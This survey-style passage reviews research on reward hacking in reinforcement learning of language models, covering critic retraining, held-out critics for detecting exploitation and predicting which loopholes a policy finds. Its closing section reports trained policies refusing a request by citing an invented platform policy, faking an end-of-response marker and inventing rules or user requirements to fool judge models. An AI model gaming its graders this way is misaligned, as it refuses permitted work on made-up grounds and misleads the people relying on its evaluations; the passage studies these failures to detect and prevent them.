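5. They chose a starting point for the policy and trained it with PPO for 6,000 steps.

The policy had 410 million parameters, and the critics had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the policy could move very far from its starting point. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds and measured the gold reward on 2,000 held-out instructions.

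In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and eventually turned negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of combining the labels, provided that the policy restarted from its original checkpoint each round. The gap between the critic's score and the gold reward also narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. The average scores understate this remaining overoptimization, because the difference between the full distributions of the critic's and the gold model's scores grew again at high divergence in every round.

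### Pooling the labels and restarting the policy

Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results. Using only the latest labels did worse, as did using a sample from every round that was no larger than one round's data. By the fourth round, the pooled critic had about four times as many labeled pairs as the others, so its advantage may simply reflect more data. Comparing the two smaller datasets is a better test of whether old labels are useful in themselves, and the mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest labels.

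Combining the critics from different rounds worked less well than training one critic on their pooled data. With 70-million-parameter critics, neither averaging the critics' scores nor averaging their parameters did noticeably better than using the newest critic alone. With 160-million-parameter critics, taking the mean or the minimum of all the critics' scores worked considerably better and came close to the pooled-data critic by the fourth round.

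The policy's starting point mattered as much as the critic. Restarting from the original checkpoint every round was the most reliable choice. When the policy instead continued from its previous state, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four despite training on newer critics. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy had settled on a narrow range of responses and produced little else for the new critic to reinforce. Starting the policy partway between its previous starting point and its latest state led to steady improvement, but the most badly overoptimized runs still did not recover.

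Restarting also erases whatever the policy had legitimately learned, and it may not remove every exploit if the starting checkpoint learned from earlier outputs. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models first imitated a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

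Wolf and colleagues' experiment has limited implications for reasoning, partly because it used small models and general instructions. More importantly, the same gold model supplied the labels and measured the final quality, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, so the measurement could not reveal errors in the labels.

### Reasoning systems in which the critic keeps learning

On problems with known answers, a program can label new solutions at almost no cost, so a critic can learn continuously instead of once per round. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced PRIME, which updates a step-level critic on every batch of solutions. *RL Tango* (2025) trains both the policy and a critic that writes out its judgments by reinforcement learning. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, alternate between updating the policy and updating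 a critic that judges whole solutions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained *DeepSeekMath-V2* to write proofs, which have no final answer to check. Only two of the four tested their method on mathematics against the same kind of critic left fixed:

| System | Source of the critic's new labels | Fixed critic as a control |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME, by Cui and colleagues | Known answers in mathematics, test cases in programming | Yes |
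| *RL Tango* | Known answers | Only on a small letter task |
| Cooper, by Hong and colleagues | A rule that confirms correct solutions, and a language model that writes wrong versions of them | Yes |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, by Shao and colleagues | Experts at first, later repeated checks by the critic itself | None reported |

PRIME's critic is itself a language model. Its score for each token, the unit of text that the model writes, is

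r(token) = β log(p(token) / p_ref(token)),

where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the token and p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model. The critic trains to make the sum of these scores predict whether the whole solution is correct. This gives a score for every step without step labels, an idea that comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The drawback is that only the sum has to be right. Two steps scored 3 and −1 fit the label exactly as well as two steps scored 1 and 1, although they tell the policy very different things. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a more recent paper on this type of critic, criticizes this mismatch between how the critic learns and how developers use it. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to models that act over many turns. Its critic learns from pairs of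 attempts at the same task, since PRIME works only when each attempt simply succeeds or fails.

As a control, Cui and colleagues trained a critic in advance on 500,000 extra solutions, then kept it fixed in one run and updated it in another. They tracked how well it could tell correct solutions from wrong ones as a 7-billion-parameter policy changed. The fixed critic started out accurate and gradually got worse, while the updated critic improved and its policy scored higher on the benchmarks. The best critic had no advance training and began as a copy of the policy's starting model. Every run also rewarded the policy for matching known answers, which probably explains why the fixed critic slowed progress instead of causing a collapse.

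A collapse did occur with Cooper's fixed critic. This 1.5-billion-parameter critic sees the known answer along with the policy's solution, so it has an easier task than most critics. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Rule only | Fixed critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.9% | 57.5% | 38.9% | 58.0% |
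| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

With the fixed critic, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while its accuracy fell. With the updated critic, the reward stayed near 0.5. This is the clearest evidence that updating a critic can prevent exploitation in mathematical reasoning. The practical gain is small, however, because the updated critic beat the rule that checks final answers by only about half a point, and the method needs that rule anyway.

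It is unclear why Cooper's updates worked. In each update, the critic learns to score a correct solution from the policy above a wrong version of it written by an assistant model. The policy's own exploits never appear among the wrong examples. The updates may raise the scores of current correct solutions, which would remove the exploits' advantage. Ordinary accuracy also seems to be a poor guide to exploitability. The critic scored 89.4% on a benchmark of fixed solutions before training and stayed around 89.7% throughout the updates, but the policy could exploit only the frozen version.

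RL Tango provides weaker evidence about exploitation. Its policy averaged 46.1% on five competition benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO, which uses no critic. The comparison with a fixed critic used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a task of joining the last letters of several words. With the critic fixed, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and ended up below ordinary GRPO. This happened because the critic gave inaccurate feedback from the start, not because the policy learned to exploit an accurate critic. The method also relies less on the critic over time. In the GRPO version, the weight on the critic's step scores falls from 10% to 0.1% during training, and the rest of the weight goes to scores based on known answers.

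Joint training also caused a problem in the experiment. Most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, so the critic quickly learned to reject everything. The researchers prevented this by giving more weight to whichever class of solutions was rarer.

### Labels without known answers

Labels are harder to obtain for proofs. Shao and colleagues used expert scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each proof to train a critic to predict the score and list the proof's flaws. The critic could earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing flaws, so they trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real. After they added the second model's rating to the reward, its average rating of the critic's analyses on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

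As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so the researchers automated the labeling. The critic analyzes each new proof many times, and the second model checks the analyses that report a flaw. If the second model confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

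Repeated analysis can turn a weak ability to detect an error into a reliable label. If each analysis has a 5% chance of spotting a flaw, and one confirmed report is enough, 64 independent analyses will catch the flaw 96% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will catch it only 6% of the time, and if it is zero, they will never catch it. When every analysis misses the flaw, the proof gets a score of 1, and the critic is trained to repeat its own mistake.

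Shao and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens. They used the final critic to grade proofs in their in-house comparison with other models, so proofs that exploited it would have counted as correct. Human experts graded the model's best proofs from competitions. By their grading, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, so these proofs cannot have been mostly exploits. But the model produced them after an extensive search, and the results don't show how much retraining the critic helped because there was no comparison with a fixed critic.

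### Searching for blind spots deliberately

Adversarial training searches for exploits directly, whereas all of the systems above wait for the policy to find one or, in Cooper's case, generate wrong solutions without looking for exploits. A developer trains a second policy, the adversary, to write wrong solutions that the critic overrates, then adds them to the critic's training data, labeled as wrong. The critic can then learn to reject an exploit before the main policy discovers it.

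Rewarding the adversary is difficult because the developer needs to know which highly scored solutions are actually bad. The developer could reward it for the difference between the target critic's score and another critic's score. In the invented example, an error that only A misses earns the adversary 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so it will find many of these errors. An error that both critics miss earns 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, the same as an ordinary correct solution, so the reward doesn't train the adversary to find it.

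Rewarding disagreement can also make critic A worse. Suppose B wrongly rejects a valid but unusual method, accepting it only 5% of the time, while A accepts it 90% of the time. The adversary then gets a reward of 0.85 for using that method, more than it gets for a real exploit. If the developer labels everything the adversary finds as wrong, A learns to reject the valid method too. The search is useful for finding candidates, but a person or system more reliable than the two critics still has to label them.

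### Retraining can pass on the labeler's blind spots

A retrained critic learns to imitate its labels, including their errors. If the labels for critic A came from critic B, A would at best learn to accept 50% of the errors in its own private blind spot and 99% of the shared ones. If the labels came from an answer key, A could learn to reject shared errors that lead to wrong answers. But the key would also label faulty solutions correct if they reach the right answer, and a critic that had rejected some of them would learn to accept them. This limitation applies to PRIME and RL Tango, whose critics score individual steps but learn only from final answers.

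Changing the critic without adding outside information offers no such correction, which fits Rentschler and Roberts's finding that letting the critic change along with the policy made little difference. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning with automated checks, proposes auditing some of the accepted responses. In simulations of simple one-step decisions, corrections based on these audits reduced reward hacking and increased correctness. Such an audit could reveal a blind spot the critics share, but only if the auditor uses a better test than they do.

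### How old blind spots can reopen

Retraining a critic can also undo earlier fixes. Once the critic learns to reject an exploit, the policy stops using it, so new batches contain no examples of it. If the critic trains only on new batches, updates aimed at other errors may gradually lead it to accept the old exploit again. The policy could then rediscover it, and training could cycle through the same few exploits without eliminating any of them.

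The most direct way to prevent a critic from forgetting earlier exploits is to keep old labels in its training data. Wolf and colleagues tested a mixed sample that kept some old labels without increasing the total, and it did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. But this was not a strict test of forgetting, because each new critic started from the same checkpoint and there were only four rounds. Critics that carry their parameters forward through hundreds of updates have more opportunity to forget, and PRIME and Cooper both update the critic on the current batch alone. Cooper's critic stayed steady in benchmark accuracy, which shows that it did not forget how to judge ordinary solutions. However, the benchmark did not include the policy's earlier exploits, so it could not detect whether the critic had started accepting them again.

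A developer could test for this by saving every exploit found during training and rescoring them all after each update. Older critics can also help, because they may still reject exploits that the newest one no longer catches. Neither safeguard is reported for any of the four reasoning systems.

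## Measuring exploitation with a critic kept out of training

To retrain a critic or stop a run in time, a developer must first notice that the policy has found an exploit. The developer can't tell this from the training critic's score, which rises whether the policy improves or exploits the critic. A held-out critic provides a second measurement. Its score isn't used in training, so training favors solutions that fool it only when they also fool the training critic.

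The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, choose the held-out critic, fix its parameters, prompt and acceptance threshold, and set aside a group of problems for evaluation.
2. Have the initial policy solve these problems and score its solutions with both critics. These scores are the baseline.
3. At regular intervals during training, have the current policy solve the same problems, and again score the same solutions with both critics.
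4. Each time, record the gap between the two average scores. Also find the items that the training critic accepts now but rejected at the previous evaluation, and record the share of them that the held-out critic rejects.

The last measure requires items that stay the same from one evaluation to the next, such as problems or rubric criteria. The policy writes new reasoning steps each time, so a developer using step-level critics would have to compare verdicts on whole solutions.

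In the invented example, suppose the policy trains on critic A alone, and critic B, which accepts half of the errors that only A misses, is held out:

| After round | Correct solutions | A accepts | B accepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 95.8% | 90.2% | 88.3% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 80.9% | 91.7% | 82.8% | 8.9 |
| 36 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 70.4% | 24.3 |

Critic B's acceptance rate starts falling at almost the same time as true accuracy, while A's keeps rising. But B's rate falls by only 18 points between rounds 2 and 36, while accuracy falls by 48, because B also accepts half of the exploits.

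### Telling exploitation from honest disagreement

Two critics can disagree even when neither is being exploited. One may be stricter, or they may interpret an ambiguous solution differently. Such disagreement exists before training, so the developer should measure how much the gap between the critics has grown since the baseline.

Even after subtracting the baseline, the gap between the critics' acceptance rates can grow without any exploitation. Suppose critic A accepts 90% of correct solutions, a stricter held-out critic accepts 80%, and each accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% because it solves more problems, the gap grows from 5 to 9 points, since the critics' acceptance rates differ only on correct solutions and there are now more of those. But the share of A's accepted solutions that the held-out critic rejects falls from 24% to 20%, assuming the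 critics' verdicts are independent among correct solutions and among wrong ones. A growing gap is therefore much stronger evidence of exploitation when this share grows too.

### The first split

Bai, Jones and colleagues introduced the method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), while training a dialogue assistant at Anthropic. Repeated human evaluation would have been slow and expensive, so they borrowed the train-test split from supervised learning. They divided about 140,000 human comparisons of responses in half and trained a separate critic on each half. They then trained the assistant using one critic's scores as the reward and used the other critic only to evaluate the result.

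The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training critic's average score rose above the held-out critic's. The researchers repeated the experiment with policies and critics of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The scores eventually diverged in every case, and larger critics were harder to exploit.

Splitting the labels reveals errors that a critic learned from its own half of the data, but not a bias that the annotators put into both halves. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two critics might fail in the same way. Another drawback is that each critic learns from only half of the labels.

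### A weak and a strong critic in medicine and science

A panel of stronger models from several developers is a more independent test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to measure exploitation on open-ended questions about medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms." The training critic judged whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the share of the total weight the response earned.

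The researchers used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in each field once with a weak critic (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), with all other settings the same. The held-out panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the panel and the training critic judged the policy's responses to the same 300 test questions.

The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

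exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training critic credits the criterion now but did not at the previous evaluation, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training critic newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with weight 5. The exploitation rate is then 50%. If any panel member had accepted it, the rate would be 0%.

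| Field | Training critic | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

High starting values can arise without any learning, even though the critic had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria before training. Suppose the policy never changes, and the critic randomly credits 97% of satisfied criteria and 10% of unsatisfied ones at each evaluation. A satisfied criterion is then newly credited 0.97 × 0.03 = 2.9% of the time, and an unsatisfied one 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of the time. If there are equally many of both, about 76% of the new credits are wrong. The starting level is therefore weak evidence of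 exploitation, and the increase matters more.

The exploitation rate could also rise without more exploitation. If the policy stops learning to satisfy new criteria, correct new credits become rarer, so the rate rises even if the number of wrong ones stays the same. This explanation is less likely because the panel's score also eventually leveled off in the runs with the strong critic, but the exploitation rate didn't rise in those runs.

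Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the strong critic reduced exploitation without eliminating it. But its flat rates might mostly reflect ordinary disagreement between critics rather than exploitation. On responses that medical and science experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, while GPT-4o-mini did worse. When the training critic and the panel are equally reliable, a rejection by the panel is weak evidence that the training critic was wrong.

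Larger policies did not exploit the weak critic any less. The researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and at all three sizes the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies also earned higher scores from the panel, so they were better at the task.

### An outside benchmark

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading, so neither the training critics nor the panel affected these scores:

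| Training step | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 200 | 0.2925 | 0.3029 |
| 350 | 0.2847 | 0.3190 |
| 450 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

With the weak critic, the score peaked at step 200 and then declined, although the training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19%. With the strong critic, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed about level. Even the exploited policy ended well above its starting point, so training had not done more harm than good, even though most of the new credits were rejected. Each configuration was run only once, so the exact timing of the peaks is uncertain.

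HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it shares a weakness with the training setup. The training rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things a response should contain and only 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. The panel compared responses from before and after training with the strong critic. When it judged by the rubric, it preferred the later response for 86% of the medical questions, but without the rubric it preferred the earlier response for 78%. The later responses were more complete but almost three times as long, and they contained more factual errors. A held-out critic that applies the same rubric as the training critic can therefore detect when the training critic misjudged a criterion, but not when the rubric lacks a criterion it should have.

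The researchers also had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 incorrect credits, then sorted the explanations. In 36% of cases the critic had accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35% it had credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. The weak critic made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The two critics apparently had similar blind spots, but the strong critic's were narrower.

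### Scoring every output exactly

A panel of models can be wrong, so its scores can't establish how much of a gap is exploitation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by using a task where a program can compute the true score. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the data involved, and the program can check all 124,416 possible requests to find the smallest sets of features that determine a decision.

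The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter to the decision, and recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set of features that the explanation cites. Because the reward depends on the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself, it is closer to step-level scoring than a check of the final answer would be.

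The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 150 steps against critics with seven kinds of flaw, while the exact program scored every output without affecting training. They then tested each policy on 96 cases from rules it had never seen. The initial policy scored 0.731, and two policies trained on the exact reward averaged 0.871. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs:

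| Flaw in the training critic | Final true reward | Loss compared with exact reward | Average features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards any set of features that is enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.20, 0.23 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Rewards recall but ignores precision | 0.692 | 0.18 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 | 0.16 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
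| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.19, 0.22 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.03, 0.07 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.00, 0.03 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | 0.01 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The policy exploited the critics in the first two rows by padding its citations with irrelevant features. Neither critic penalized this, because citing more features can't make a sufficient set insufficient or lower recall. In one example, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55, but the critic gave it a perfect 1.00. On the test cases, the first critic's average score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a developer who monitored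 only their length would have missed the exploit.

The other losses had different causes. The critic that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. Its score was far above the true reward from the start, so the policy had not created the gap. Random misreading weakened the signal but gave the policy nothing consistent to exploit. The loss was 0.05 at a 5% misreading rate and 0.23 at 30%. In these runs the critic's score ended below the true reward, so a developer watching for the training score to exceed the true reward would have missed the damage.

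The language-model critic shows why the baseline matters. Before training, it scored explanations 0.884 on average, while their true reward averaged 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. Instead, by the end of training, the policy matched those trained on the exact reward. The critic scored explanations too high but ranked them well, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on ranking.

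Arunkumar and colleagues measured this ability in advance. They gave each critic prepared explanations of known quality and recorded its selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The error was 0.21 for the critic that rewarded any sufficient set and 0.09 for the language model. For the same selection error and the same share of useful training steps, a critic that tended to overrate explanations did roughly 2.3 times as much damage as one that tended to underrate them.

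When the researchers rewrote the training code and ran it with other settings and a second model, the same kinds of failure recurred, but the amount of damage changed. In ten new runs with the critic that rewarded any sufficient set, quality fell by between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaws a policy will exploit than of how much quality it will lose.

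### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Selection error describes only the critic. But training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy sometimes writes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined both requirements in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f.

N is the number of solutions sampled per training step, p is the share of the initial policy's solutions that contain the exploit, and f is the share of those that the critic accepts. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

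The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. The critics were language models that compared the policy's answer with the correct one. The 14 kinds of exploit studied were all answers without real work, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The initial policy produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that contained them at different rates. They then trained it for 300 steps with 256 solutions per step, using only the critic's verdict as reward. The held-out measure was a program that checks answers.

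An exploit counted as found when, at two evaluations in a row, the share of wrong but accepted outputs of that kind was at least 5 percentage points higher than before training. Measuring the rise kept the critic's initial errors from counting as exploitation.

The policy found an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit it found was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent exploit in only 2. Each measure was also scored on how well it separated exploits the policy found from those it did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, acceptance rate alone 0.937, frequency alone 0.847, and the critic's ordinary accuracy 0.379. One critic with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related critic with 93.3% accuracy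 was exploited in one.

Six further runs tested the prediction more directly. Each initial policy had learned two exploits, one that it wrote more often and one that the critic accepted more often. Two of these runs show how the prediction works:

| Run | Exploit | Share of solutions | Accepted | Exposure | First exploit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims authority for the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
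| 1 | Claims to be correct without working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Claims to be correct without working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 2 | Imitates a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The exploit with the higher exposure appeared first in all six runs, always within the range of steps the researchers had predicted. The step at which an exploit appeared was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. By their formula, an exploit with an exposure of 2 would appear around step 138 and one with an exposure of 4 around step 68.

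On easy problems, the policy found no exploits despite the exposure. If most solutions in a GRPO group are correct, an accepted exploit gets a reward only slightly above the group's average. On hard problems, where the critics accepted only about a fifth of the solutions, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on the update as on easy problems. This is a concern because developers are most likely to need a learned critic on hard problems.

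The method predicts only the first exploit. In six runs another exploit appeared later, and the critic always accepted it more often than the first. The prediction also requires a list of possible exploits and a way to detect them, which is feasible for crude strings like these but much harder for a subtle error in a proof. It is also unknown whether the results hold for larger policies, or for exploits that arise without deliberate fine-tuning.

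### What a gap should trigger

A widening gap is a reason to investigate, but not always to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak critic, the exploitation rate increased while the policy was still improving. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. A developer who stopped at the first sign of exploitation would have lost much of the real gain. It is better to stop when the held-out score stops rising.

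Small drops can be due to chance. With 300 problems and an acceptance rate near 50%, the standard error of a single measurement is about 2.9 percentage points. Reusing the same problems makes estimates of the differences between checkpoints somewhat more precise. A rule like that of Lyu and colleagues, which requires a change of a set size at two evaluations in a row, guards against reacting to a single bad sample.

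Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that doesn't need a panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The signal's correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical runs with the weak critic, it identified the best checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies and was 75 steps early for the 32-billion-parameter one.

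After stopping, the developer can roll back to the checkpoint with the highest held-out score. This recovers the lost quality, but none of these studies tested what happens when training resumes from there. Resuming with the same critic and settings would probably lead to the same exploit, perhaps sooner if the policy already writes it more often than it did at the start. Blocking only that exploit may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first exploit, the policy found a different one each time, only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the first one in the original runs.

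To continue training, the developer therefore usually needs new labels. The newly credited items that the held-out critic rejects are the natural ones to label first, because they are the most likely to be exploits. The labels should come from people or an answer key, since the held-out critic may be wrong. If most of the rejections are justified, the developer can use the labels to retrain the training critic. If most are not, the gap comes from the held-out critic being too strict, and training can continue.

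## When a held-out critic stops being an independent test

A held-out critic can reveal an exploit only if it rejects solutions that use the exploit. Suppose in the invented example, the policy trains on the average of critics A and B. The developer holds out a third critic, which accepts 90% of correct solutions and 99% of the errors that A and B both miss. After 60 rounds, about a third of the solutions contain such errors. The training critics and the held-out critic both accept 93% of all solutions, so the gap between their acceptance rates is zero.

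Eisenstein and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their evaluator trained on the critics' own labels detected less reward hacking than one not trained on those labels. A held-out critic can also lose its independence during training. The policy may learn outputs that mislead critics in general, or the developer may make too many decisions based on the held-out scores.

### Errors in the reference

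A developer can check whether a held-out critic shares the training critics' errors by comparing all of their scores with scores from a more trusted source. But that source has errors too, and these can make the critics' errors look more or less similar than they are.

Let q be a solution's true quality, q + eⱼ the score from critic j, and q + η the score from the reference. The developer can observe only the difference between the two scores, eⱼ − η, so the reference's error becomes part of every critic's apparent error. Afrin and Shihab prove that if η is independent of the critics' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the variance of each apparent error and to the covariance of every pair. An error shared by all the critics would have the same effect. The critics' disagreement stays the same, because subtracting one number from all their scores doesn't change the spread.

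Suppose four critics' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, which makes the four equivalent to 2.5 independent critics. If a developer measures their errors against a reference whose own errors also have a variance of 1, the correlation appears to be (0.2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.6, and the effective number of critics appears to be 1.43. The developer might then discard a useful ensemble.

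The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the reference has the same blind spot as the critics, η contains the same error as every eⱼ. The subtraction removes this shared error, so the critics look more independent than they are.

Two references can remove the noise. Let e be the error of a critic or of an ensemble's average score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two references, all with a mean of zero. If the three are independent, then

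average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = Var(e),

because every other product averages zero. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation of four critics with a correlation of 0.5, whose average error has a true variance of 0.625:

| Variance of each reference's noise | Estimate from one reference | Estimate from two references |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
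| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The simulation made the references' errors independent by construction, but the errors of real references may not be independent. Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-family reward model with a Mistral-family one on solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

These are correlations between scores, not errors, but they still bear on the assumption. Two references that measure the same quality with independent errors should correlate positively, so the −0.21 suggests that the correction would not have worked on the open-ended prompts. If the references were equally noisy and their errors were independent, the 0.42 would mean that each one's noise had about 1.4 times the variance of quality. On the GSM8K problems with at least one correct solution among eight,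 the references ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time, compared with 62% for an ensemble of smaller reward models. They were therefore only slightly more reliable than the critics a developer would use them to check.

Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a learned critic. An exact checker has no error if quality means a correct final answer, so it doesn't need a second reference. But if quality means sound reasoning, the checker wrongly accepts solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. A learned critic may overrate the same solutions, and then their errors are no longer independent and the correction fails.

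### Deception that carries over to other critics

A policy can also learn outputs that deceive a critic it never trained against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in general instruction following, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold critic was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 critics on about 164,000 of its scores. Some of these critics gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first, having learned to do so partly by imitating the gold critic's reasoning. They then trained three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold critic score the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

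With critics that gave a score immediately, the policies' training scores rose to nearly the maximum while their gold scores eventually collapsed. Larger critics delayed the collapse, but even a 14-billion-parameter critic didn't prevent it, with or without a KL penalty. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning critics, the gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who watched only the gap between the two scores would have concluded that the reasoning critics had solved the problem.

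But the high scores came from deception, not quality. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning critic, refused, citing a platform policy that didn't exist. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal and made up a rule against writing essays. The gold critic treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The gold critic was already instructed to give adversarial outputs very low scores, and rewriting its instructions to target this strategy did not help.

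To see whether the deception would work on another critic, the researchers tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. They also trained a second Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic that compares pairs of responses. The table shows win rates after the benchmark's adjustment for writing style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
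|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Both 8-billion-parameter policies did far better than a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. Without the style adjustment, the policy trained on comparisons won 99.2% of the time on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. It added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the other response for ignoring them.

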